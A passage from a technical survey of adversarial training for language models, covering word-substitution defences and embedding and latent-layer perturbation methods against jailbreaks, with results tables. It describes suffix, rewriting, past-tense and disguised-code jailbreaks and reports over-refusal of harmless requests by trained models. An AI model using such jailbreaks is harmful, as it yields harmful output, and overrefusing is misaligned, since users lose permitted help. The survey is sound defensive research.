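A budget of 1 gave the same results as no limit, evidently because the perturbations never grew that large. Li and colleagues call 0.01 a typical setting and attribute it to the FreeLB paper, but that paper used 0.15 to 0.6. Their FreeLB baseline scored 31.6 percent under TextFooler, close to the result for a budget of 0.01, so part of FreeLB++'s lead may come from comparison with a baseline that had an unusually small budget.

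With PGD, a budget of 0.1 for the whole text already doubled accuracy under TextFooler. If words in BERT-base are spaced at all like those in the very small BERT, that budget is too small to cover even one typical swap, let alone nine. The training therefore probably protects the model by making it less sensitive in general, not by exposing it to the attacker's texts.

Li and colleagues also found a weakness in some rival results. Defences that average over randomly altered copies of a text can add up either the scores or the votes. Switching from scores to votes raised SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 31.8 to 78.6 percent. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so a single swap seldom changes the output and the attacker can't tell which swaps help. As with gradient masking in images, the attack fails because it has no signal to follow, and texts that fool the model may still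 exist.

### Perturbations for individual tokens

FreeLB starts from fresh noise in every batch and sets one limit on perturbation size for the whole text. Li and Qiu (2020) changed both in *TAVAT*. Their method, token-aware virtual adversarial training, stores a perturbation for every word in the vocabulary, starts from it when the word appears again, and saves the updated version afterwards. It also rescales each token's perturbation separately, so tokens with larger perturbations can move further than the rest. Despite its name, the method trains against the true labels, as FreeLB does.

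On the RTE development set, BERT-base scored 74.0 percent with this method and 70.0 with Li and Qiu's version of FreeLB, which did not keep the dropout mask fixed. The difference was smaller on the test set, 71.0 against the published 70.1. The stored perturbations seemed to contain useful information, since adding them to BERT's embeddings before ordinary fine-tuning raised RTE accuracy from 63.5 to 72.0 percent. Perturbations learned on a different task, CoLA, raised it to 70.0.

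Token-aware training added little robustness to changed words. Li and Qiu report 15.8 percent accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 13.6 for ordinary BERT, although the attack had to change 17.3 percent of the words rather than 6.1. The figures for ordinary BERT match those of Jin and colleagues, so the two models probably came from different training runs. The clean accuracy in the same table, 98.9 percent, conflicts with the 95.7 given elsewhere in the paper. In the controlled comparison by Li and colleagues, token-aware training scored 31.0 percent under TextFooler on AG News and 28.2 on IMDB, slightly below FreeLB on both.

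### Searching between synonyms

Another way to fit the perturbation to language is to search only among mixtures of real substitutes. If a word has substitutes with embeddings v₁ to v_m, counting the word itself, every point in their convex hull is a weighted average

w₁v₁ + … + w_m v_m

with weights that are never negative and add up to one. ASCC, the method of Dong and colleagues, computes the weights by applying a softmax to m unrestricted numbers. The attack adjusts those numbers by gradient steps and can never leave the hull, so it needs no projection. Training then adds the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions to the ordinary loss, as VAT does.

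A point halfway between the embeddings of "fine" and "great" is still not a word, so ASCC penalises the attack for spreading its weight over several substitutes. On IMDB, with a convolutional network, the penalty raised accuracy from 61.6 to 75.7 percent under PWWS, an attack that greedily swaps words for dictionary synonyms.

Dong and colleagues also trained an LSTM with an L2 ball around each word, trying radii from 0.1 to 1 and keeping the best. Under a genetic attack, which repeatedly selects and recombines altered texts, accuracy was 1.0 percent with ordinary training, 20.1 percent with the ball and 79.0 percent with the hull. For BERT on IMDB, the hull raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4 to 70.2 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2 to 77.5 percent.

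Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, had used the hull slightly earlier. Their method, DNE, starts at a random point in the hull, takes gradient steps from there and trains on every point along the way. At test time it averages predictions over random points around each word. An attacker may already have replaced the word by then, so the training hull also includes synonyms of synonyms. With an LSTM on IMDB, Zhou and colleagues measured these accuracies:

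| Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Random synonyms | 89.7 | 37.7 | 8.1 |
| Adversarial substitutions | 85.6 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Interval bounds | 76.8 | 72.2 | 64.3 |
| DNE | 88.2 | 82.3 | 77.2 |

When a model trains on actual substitutions, every example is a possible text, but they cover only a tiny sample of the combinations. Dong and colleagues put the average number for an IMDB review at 6¹⁰⁸. Training on one synonym at a time also shifts its embedding relative to the others, while training on a point in the hull updates all of them together. DNE's advantage over training on real substitutions was much smaller on BERT. On SNLI, an inference dataset, accuracy under the genetic attack was 61.6 percent with DNE and 58.2 percent with training on adversarial substitutions.

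Random perturbations failed against the stronger attack, as they had on images. Replacing words with random synonyms gave 8.1 percent accuracy under the genetic attack. When Zhou and colleagues removed the gradient search from DNE but kept the random points, accuracy under that attack fell by 34.6 points, while clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The adversarial direction therefore matters a great deal for resisting changed words, though the evidence that it matters for clean accuracy is weak.

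These high figures depend on the attacker and the defender using the same synonyms. When the lists differed in Li and colleagues' comparison, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 28.7 percent for DNE and 28.2 percent for ASCC, both below FreeLB. When the defenses used the attacker's list, accuracy rose to 44.9 and 39.0 percent. A plain ball around the embedding is a poor fit for any particular synonym list, but it doesn't require the defender to guess the attacker's list correctly.

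### Certified bounds

All the accuracies so far are upper limits, whereas a certified method proves that no permitted substitution can change the answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation, which calculates layer by layer the lowest and highest values that each unit in the network could take. Training then minimises the resulting upper bound on the loss. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same technique to both character and word substitutions.

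The intervals are wider than they need to be. In the toy example, a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) gives "good", "fine" and "great" scores of 2.8, 3.3 and 4.1. The rectangle around the three words allows scores from 2.5 to 4.5, although no permitted word scores below 2.8 or above 4.1. Every additional layer loosens the bounds further in this way. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially with depth and are too loose to use on BERT. Its method certifies 76.45 percent of IMDB examples, but like the others it covers only word substitutions from a given list.

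### Larger perturbations and the cost in clean accuracy

FreeLB++ improved both robustness and clean accuracy, but text models probably still face the trade-off between the two seen in image models. As Li and colleagues increased the number of steps, clean accuracy peaked at 5, while accuracy under attack kept rising until 10 steps with PGD and 30 with FreeLB.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, measured the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness by varying the perturbation step size for BERT-base on SST-2. As the perturbations grew, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, until training failed to converge. FreeLB converged at larger step sizes than PGD did, but improved robustness less.

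They explain this with a first-order Taylor expansion. Suppose that each attack step is the gradient times the step size, δₜ = ηgₜ. It then raises the loss by about gₜ·δₜ = ‖δₜ‖²/η, and after K steps

ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(θ, x, y) + (1/η) Σₜ ‖δₜ‖²

The adversarial loss thus contains the clean loss plus an extra term that grows with the perturbations. PGD trains only at the end of the attack and counts every step fully. FreeLB averages over the path, so later steps count for less. With K = 3, the weights add up to 3 for PGD and 2 for FreeLB. (FreeLB as published never trains on its last step, which would make the total 1.)

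The derivation leaves out the normalisation that these methods use in practice. If every step has length η, the derivation's extra term is always Kη, a constant that can't influence training. The correct term is η times the sum of the gradient lengths, which penalises steep slopes. In the logistic example from the FreeLB section, two steps of 0.05 give an estimate of 0.313 + 0.067 + 0.080 = 0.460, close to the exact loss of 0.474. The main conclusion still holds, since a larger step gives the penalty more weight relative to the clean loss. But a first-order expansion holds only for small perturbations, so it explains little about why training collapses under large ones.

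Their remedy is to learn how much each step should count. The model trains at

x + β(w₁δ₁ + … + w_Kδ_K)

where the weights w add up to one and β is K for PGD and (K + 1)/2 for FreeLB. While θ changes to lower the loss, the weights change to raise it. These are the accuracies on SST-2, where ordinary training gave 92.32 percent on clean text and 8.14 under TextFooler:

| Method | Clean | TextFooler | Clean, learned weights | TextFooler, learned weights |
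|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.11 | 12.96 | 88.99 | 16.06 |
| FreeLB | 92.20 | 9.98 | 91.63 | 15.69 |
| Token-aware | 91.40 | 11.93 | 91.51 | 18.46 |

The learned weights improved robustness on SST-2 with little downside. On both IMDB and AG News, however, they slightly raised accuracy under TextFooler for PGD and slightly lowered it for the other two methods. Even the most robust model on SST-2 misclassified more than four fifths of the sentences under attack.

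Training on real word substitutions made a much larger difference. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to the training data, the accuracy of PGD with learned weights under TextFooler attack rose from 16.1 to 52.5 percent. They warn that the gain partly reflects leaked information, because attacks share lists of replacement words.

### Paraphrases and chat models

In everyday use, chat models face this problem when users word the same request differently. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tested Llama-2-13b-chat on RobustAlpaca, a set of 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. The model's best answer to a request could score twice as high as its worst. The paraphrases that produced the worst answers tended to lie further from the original in the model's hidden layers, though the rank correlation between this distance and the drop in quality was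 a modest 0.36.

Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, perturbs one hidden layer and reverses the usual roles of size and loss. PGD limits the size of δ and looks for the highest loss. Here the inner loop looks for the largest δ that keeps the loss nearly the same:

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) − ℓ(θ, x, y)| ≤ τ

The tolerance τ is a proxy for the requirement that a paraphrase keep its meaning, on the assumption that a real paraphrase would hardly change the loss on a good answer. The inner loop alternates between enlarging δ and adjusting a penalty that grows whenever the loss changes too much. The outer loop then fixes δ and trains the model to give the good answer despite it. A random share of the examples is used for ordinary fine-tuning instead.

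If the constraint holds, the perturbation barely raises the loss, so the outer loop has little added loss to reduce. The method is then closer to regularisation with large, mostly harmless perturbations than to training on worst cases.

Fu and Barez compared each answer with one from GPT-4, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The worst win rate takes the least successful of a model's answers to each request, then averages over requests. These are the win rates for two base models, in percent:

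| Training | Llama-3-8b, worst | Llama-3-8b, average | Mistral-7b, worst | Mistral-7b, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 |
| Added paraphrases | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 |
| Consistency between paraphrases | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 |
| Ordinary latent perturbations | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 |

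The method had the best average on both models, but other methods did better on the worst case, which it was mainly meant to improve. Its gains are also small compared with the uncertainty. In the paper's ablation, the same method on the same Llama model has a worst win rate of 4.98 percent instead of 1.99, a difference several times larger than its lead over ordinary fine-tuning. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed.

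The benefit was larger after a further stage of training on human-style preferences between answers. Starting that stage from the perturbation-trained Llama model instead of the ordinary one raised the average win rate from 24.61 to 31.53 percent and the best from 60.95 to 71.20 percent. The worst rose only from 4.83 to 5.12 percent, so the perturbations improved the model's typical answers far more than they protected it against unfavorable wording.

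## Embedding perturbations as a defence against jailbreaks, 2024 onwards

The wording of a request can also determine whether a chat model answers it. Jailbreaks exploit this to get harmful answers. In some, a person or another language model rewrites the request, and in others a program adds tokens to it.

A classifier's loss depends on a single label, whereas a chat model's loss is the sum of the losses on every token in its answer. Any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, but a jailbreak has to produce harmful content, so attackers usually search for changes that make one particular harmful answer more likely. They also don't have to preserve the prompt's original meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. This requirement removes the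 dispute over whether word swaps preserve meaning, but a model can meet it by refusing everything.

### Training on searched prompts

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used a shared set of harmful requests to test 18 automated attacks on 33 language models. It also introduced R2D2, which fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests after a program has added an adversarial suffix. The paper called the method highly efficient, but finding each suffix takes a long search because tokens cannot change gradually. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) counted 2,570 forward and backward passes for one adversarial prompt. One update of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, took 1,568 seconds on one graphics processor.

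### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the text search with gradient steps on the embeddings, which need 20 passes per prompt. Their method is called continuous adversarial training (CAT). Let x be the embeddings of a harmful request, y a refusal (always "Sorry, I can't do that") and ŷ a harmful answer. One update runs as follows:

1. With θ fixed, repeat ten times: δ ← Π[ δ + η sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ, θ)) ], where the gradient is with respect to δ.
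2. Compute the adversarial loss, −log p(y | x + δ, θ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ, θ).
3. Add the utility loss, −log p(y′ | x′, θ), where x′ and y′ come from ordinary conversations.
4. Update θ on the sum.

The first part of the adversarial loss trains the model towards refusal, and the second trains it away from compliance. The L2 norm of each token's perturbation is limited to 5 to 10 percent of the average length of the model's embeddings. Training adjusts only small matrices added to the linear layers (an adapter), so the model cannot weaken the perturbation by enlarging its embeddings.

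The second part of the loss has no lower limit. It falls by 2.3 whenever the probability of the harmful answer falls tenfold, whether from 0.1 to 0.01 or from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰, so training could keep lowering that probability long after it had become negligible. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cutoffs to both parts. R2D2 instead uses −log(1 − p(ŷ)), which levels off without a cutoff, but Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a model that was both robust and useful with that version.

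Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Let θ₀ be the original parameters and define

h = log[ p(y | x + δ, θ) / p(y | x, θ₀) ] − log[ p(ŷ | x + δ, θ) / p(ŷ | x, θ₀) ]

CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the log of the ratio between the trained model's odds of refusal over compliance under attack and the original model's odds on the clean prompt. With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so the trained model's odds should be e², or about 7.4, times the original's. The loss penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short, which limits how far the model drifts. The original model always receives the clean prompt, because perturbing its input as well made training unstable. VAT also compares against a fixed target, but takes it from the current model rather than the original.

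Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of these requests for which an attack succeeded. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The last column gives the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Training | Suffix attack | Rewriting attack | MMLU | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
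| Gemma-2B | Original | 70 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 15 | 38.3 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25 | 40 | 69.4 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 40 | 67.3 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 67.2 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 90 | 54.3 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 42.5 | 10 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 43.0 | 95 |

CAT greatly reduced the success of suffix attacks on every model, although the training included no suffixes. It did nothing to protect Phi-3 against attacks that rewrite the prompt, and little to protect Mistral. MMLU scores hardly changed, but MT-Bench scores fell from 5.8 to 4.6 out of 10 for Gemma and from 6.7 to 5.8 for Mistral.

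When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO but without perturbing the embeddings, its robustness did not improve. A one-step attack gave about the same robustness as a ten-step attack, but slightly worse utility. Increasing the perturbation budget ε or decreasing β made Gemma more robust but lowered its MMLU score, and the most robust versions had no useful ability left.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

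Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation deeper into the network. Let f be the early layers, which turn an input into internal activations, and g the rest. Latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

This is the min-max objective with δ added after f. Casper and colleagues wanted to guard against failures whose triggering inputs nobody has yet found, rather than attackers who can alter activations. They reasoned that later layers represent ideas more abstractly, so a small shift there might set off such a failure.

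The researchers compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with random perturbations of the same size. On ImageNet photographs, LAT gave all the best combinations of clean accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks. Its advantage was much smaller on a text task, recognising descriptions of injuries, where it improved a summary measure of the trade-off by about 1 percent more than embedding perturbations did. At some points on the trade-off curve, embedding perturbations or random noise did better. In some settings, adversarial training of either kind also made a chat model more likely to show a harmful behaviour that the researchers had planted in it.

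In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed the attack at a specific harmful answer, as CAT does. They perturbed four layers at once, each with its own L2 budget, and combined this with perturbed embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary refusal training cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 19.7 to 3.9 percent but raised that of rewriting attacks from 8.9 to 14.3 percent. With the perturbations, suffix attacks succeeded 0.9 percent of the time and rewriting attacks 3.3 percent, while MMLU fell from 63.9 to 61.3. Training against an attack without a specific target gave similar protection against some jailbreaks but much less against others.

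In these figures, refusal training alone provided much of the protection against suffix attacks, unlike in the Gemma experiment. The absolute success rates are also uncertain, because an automatic grader judged the answers and Sheshadri and colleagues estimated by hand that in some cases most of the "successes" it recorded were false alarms.

### Why the protection might reach real text

As with word swaps, the perturbation budgets are too small to cover the attacks. If two token embeddings of similar length are nearly at right angles, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that length, but CAT shifts each embedding by at most a tenth of the average length. A jailbreak suffix also adds tokens, whereas the perturbations only shift the embeddings of existing ones. Any protection against jailbreaks therefore depends on the model generalising from the training perturbations to quite different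 changes in the input.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma's loss under suffix attacks and under embedding attacks. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, which differed in their training budgets. The result therefore shows that a larger budget helped against both attacks, but not that the two kinds of robustness are correlated in general.

The bound that Fu and Wang proved offers a possible theoretical reason. Their simplified transformer learns from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N pairs of an input vector and a number, where the number is a hidden linear function of the input, and the model has to predict the number for one more input. An embedding matrix first multiplies every input. During training the adversary shifts each embedded example by up to ε. During testing it shifts the last M raw inputs by up to ρ, as a stand-in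 for a suffix. The error under attack is then at most

C₁ (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The σ's are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches different directions. With singular values of 1 and 2, the fraction is 17 at ε = 0, 8.5 at ε = 1 and 1 at ε = 2.

The bound contains the scale loophole that Miyato and colleagues had closed by normalising embeddings. Doubling ε and every singular value leaves the fraction unchanged, so a larger ε helps only if the embeddings do not grow with it. The formula for the trained model also shows that, for any given embedding matrix, the prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows, whatever the prompt contains. At that extreme, the model resists every attack because its examples no longer affect its prediction, much like a chat model that refuses every request.

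Unlike a chat model, the model in this setting has a single attention layer without the usual softmax, predicts one number instead of an answer, and faces attacks on continuous vectors. The proof also requires embeddings with no more dimensions than the raw inputs. It shows one case of robustness carrying over from embeddings to inputs, but doesn't explain why CAT stopped particular jailbreaks.

The bound suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small. Replacing singular values of 1 and 2 with 1.5 and 1.5 lowers the fraction at ε = 1 from 8.5 to 1.7. Fu and Wang therefore modified CAT to penalise the spread of the singular values. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

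| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, with penalty | Suffix success, CAT | Suffix success, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

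The penalty did not improve both robustness and utility on any model. On Vicuna and Mistral it greatly improved utility but slightly reduced robustness. On the other four it improved robustness but reduced utility, with a large loss on Llama-3.1. The comparison also varied the weight of the adversarial loss, which Fu and Wang set to 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in their own method. That difference could by itself explain the better utility on Vicuna and Mistral. When they varied the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models, the results showed no clear trend. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser rescales gradients and hides the effect, but the penalty may have little effect.

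With CAT, Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0 to 15.8 percent. The small change in MMLU in the earlier experiments gave no sign of this loss of usefulness.

### Attacks that the perturbations miss

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, asked what share of harmful requests gets through if an attacker can try several attacks in turn. Their method, MixAT, replaces half of the harmful requests with persuasive paraphrases and then perturbs the embeddings, so the search for the perturbation δ starts from different places. They compared it with earlier methods on Zephyr-7B. XSTest consists of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal, and the table gives the percentage that the model answered. Training costs are in dollars.

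| Training | Any attack | Suffix | Rewriting | MMLU | XSTest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 56.2 | 98.8 | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 56.1 | 33.6 | 192 |
| CAT | 67.5 | 12.5 | 55.0 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 20 |
| LAT | 97.5 | 45.0 | 85.0 | 55.4 | 93.2 | 8 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 56.4 | 94.0 | 9 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 | 11 |
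| MixAT with searched suffixes | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 80 |

Adding perturbations to the paraphrases cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 55.0 to 12.5 percent, and adding paraphrases to the perturbations cut the success rate of rewriting attacks from 55.0 percent to zero. The defence was weaker when Dékány and colleagues alternated between paraphrases and perturbed requests instead of combining them, with at least one attack succeeding on 22.5 percent of requests. Preparing the adversarial examples in advance on the original model also weakened the defence, raising the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 25 to 52.5 percent on Llama-3-8B.

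Each percentage comes from 40 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. The LAT row probably understates the method's robustness, because the group found LAT hard to tune on Zephyr. On Llama-3-8B, the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released let through 40.0 percent of requests, compared with 82.5 percent for CAT.

The results in the table reverse one of the earlier findings. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that rewriting succeeded much more often against R2D2 than against CAT on Zephyr (40 and 10 percent in their text, 60 and 0 percent in their chart). In the table, it succeeds on 7.5 percent of requests against R2D2 and 55.0 percent against CAT, or 42.5 percent against the released version of CAT. Success rates evidently depend a great deal on how researchers run the attack.

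Estimates of how much more computation R2D2 needs vary just as widely. By Xhonneux and colleagues' totals, its whole training takes about 300 times as many passes as CAPO's and 700 times as many as CAT's. Sheshadri and colleagues' combined method used about 1/36 of R2D2's processor time. In dollars, R2D2 costs about ten times as much as CAT. The gap is smaller in dollars probably because most of R2D2's passes only evaluate candidate prompts, and a processor can evaluate many of those at once. The dollar figures are the most useful for choosing a method, and by that measure the continuous methods are still clearly cheaper.

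Hu and colleagues changed the prompts more radically. They note that models which resist optimised attacks can still fail when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a text generator that can work backwards from a harmful answer to varied prompts that might lead to it, and then applies CAT's perturbations to those prompts. They tested it on 100 harmful requests, with these results in percent:

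| Training | Llama-3-8B, any attack | XSTest | Qwen2.5-14B, any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 66.0 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 88 | 46.4 | 93 | 54.4 |
| LAT | 94 | 44.4 | – | – |
| MixAT with searched suffixes | 77 | 45.6 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 88 | 53.6 | – | – |
| DAT | 36 | 46.4 | 18 | 46.4 |

MixAT's protection looks far weaker here than in its original tests because Hu and colleagues added an attack that uses the same generator as DAT's training prompts. This overlap also makes DAT look stronger. The result for the model trained without perturbations is less affected. An attack based on small variations of the text succeeded on 88 percent of requests against that model and on none against DAT or CAT. Perturbed embeddings therefore seem to protect well against small changes to a prompt, while resistance to new ways of asking comes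 mostly from more varied training prompts.

Earlier versions of LAT train against one perturbation at a time, which tends to produce one kind of compliance. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead search for many perturbation directions at an early layer, choosing ones that cause large shifts at a later layer that differ from one another. To do this, they maximise the sum of the singular values of the matrix of shifts, which is 1.4 for two identical shifts of length 1 and 2 for two at right angles. Random directions rarely produced a jailbreak, but after the search different directions led to role-play, code or answers in other languages. On Llama-3-8B, under an attack that disguises requests as code, their method reduced a score for harmful answers (lower is better) to 8.3, compared with 19.2 for targeted LAT and 22.3 for the original model.

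Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the same perturbations but give more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. In place of the average adversarial loss, their method, WARDEN, minimises a quantity built around

T log( average of exp(loss / T) )

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, this is close to the average of 2 when T is large. At T = 1 it is 2.43, and the harder example has 88 percent of the influence on training. As T approaches zero, only the harder example counts. The theory limits how far the weights may move from equal ones, measured by KL divergence, and T either follows from that limit at each step or is learned along with θ. These are some of the results in percent, with attack success averaged over four kinds of attack:

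| Model and method | Attack success, before | With WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, before | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, T learned | 6.3 | 0 | 100 | 65 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, T computed | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT, T learned | 3.1 | 1.3 | 90 | 100 |

The reweighting helped most where the original method had left many failures, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests on Zephyr and, in one version, on Llama-3. The low averages are not comparable with the earlier figures for "any attack". The released CAT version of Zephyr averages 5 percent here, but in Dékány and colleagues' tests at least one attack succeeded against it on 70 percent of requests. The four attacks also do not include rewriting by another language model, which was CAT's main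 weakness.

### Refusing harmless requests

In chat models, the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness shows up as excessive refusal. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program shares words with a request to hurt someone, so training a model to refuse across a wide region around the harmful request may well make it refuse the harmless question too.

Many standard tests cannot detect whether a model refuses harmless requests. MMLU usually runs without the chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message in normal use, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model may refuse far more with the template than without it. ARC, another common test, only compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and that the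 polite form also got it to answer harmful requests. R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse commands because its training requests were mostly commands. It answered only 42.5 percent of harmless requests phrased as commands, compared with 97.5 percent for CAT and 72.5 percent for CAPO on the same base model.

The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama-3 model answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of their harmful ones. When Dékány and colleagues tested the released model, it answered all 40 of Xhonneux and colleagues' simple harmless requests but only 63.6 percent of XSTest, where the original Llama-3 answered 98.0 percent. MixAT did worse on the same model, answering 85 percent of the simple requests and 40.0 percent of XSTest. A high score on easy requests is therefore weak evidence that a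 model will answer other harmless requests. XSTest scores are not comparable across groups either, since Hu and colleagues give the original Llama-3 only 66.0. They also warn that circuit breakers, a rival defence, had XSTest in its training data, so its high score there may not carry over to other requests.

Several methods try to recover the lost helpfulness. The simplest is to scale the adapter after training, which moves the model between its original and its adversarially trained state. Dékány and colleagues tried factors between 0 and 1.5. Factors from 0.5 to 1 kept most of MixAT's robustness with little loss of utility, while factors above 1 led to heavy refusal. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, train the model against an attack that removes the internal feature associated with refusal,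 then correct excessive refusals at each layer while the model is answering.

Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts close in meaning to harmful ones. The original Llama-3-8B refused 10.0 percent of them. It refused 38.4 percent after targeted LAT and 19.5 percent after training with their method, which therefore avoided about two thirds of the increase. Their method avoided more than half of the increase on Qwen2.5-7B but very little on Mistral. Their training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, so the improvement may be smaller on harmless requests of a different kind.

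### The utility term and the smoothness term

CAT's utility loss trains the model on written answers to ordinary requests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a KL penalty generally worked better, and Hu and colleagues also use one:

KL[ p(·|x′, θ₀) ‖ p(·|x′, θ) ]

Here x′ is a harmless prompt and θ₀ is again the original model. The formula looks like the smoothness term of VAT and TRADES, but it does a different job:

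| | Smoothness term | KL utility term |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the trained model | The training example, perturbed | A harmless prompt, unaltered |
| Target | The model's prediction on the clean example | The original model's prediction on the same prompt |
| What it discourages | Changes in the answer under small shifts | Changes in behaviour during training |
| Trivial solution | The same answer to every input | No change from the original model |

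Raising α in TRADES makes an image classifier more robust and less accurate, whereas raising the weight of the utility term makes a chat model more helpful and less robust. In earlier work, the penalty most similar to the utility term is SMART's proximal penalty, whose target also comes from older parameters.

A smoothness term on harmful prompts could not replace the adversarial loss, because it would preserve the model's existing behaviour, whether that is refusal or compliance. The written refusals in CAT specify the right answer, as labels do for a classifier.

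Chen and colleagues combine the two ideas. They also perturb harmless prompts, and penalise the divergence between the original model's prediction without the perturbation and the trained model's prediction with it. This penalty encourages stable predictions under perturbation, and its target cannot drift during training. Perturbing harmless prompts also removes a possible shortcut. If training perturbed only harmful prompts, the model could learn to refuse whenever its activations were unusual, without getting any better at recognising harm.
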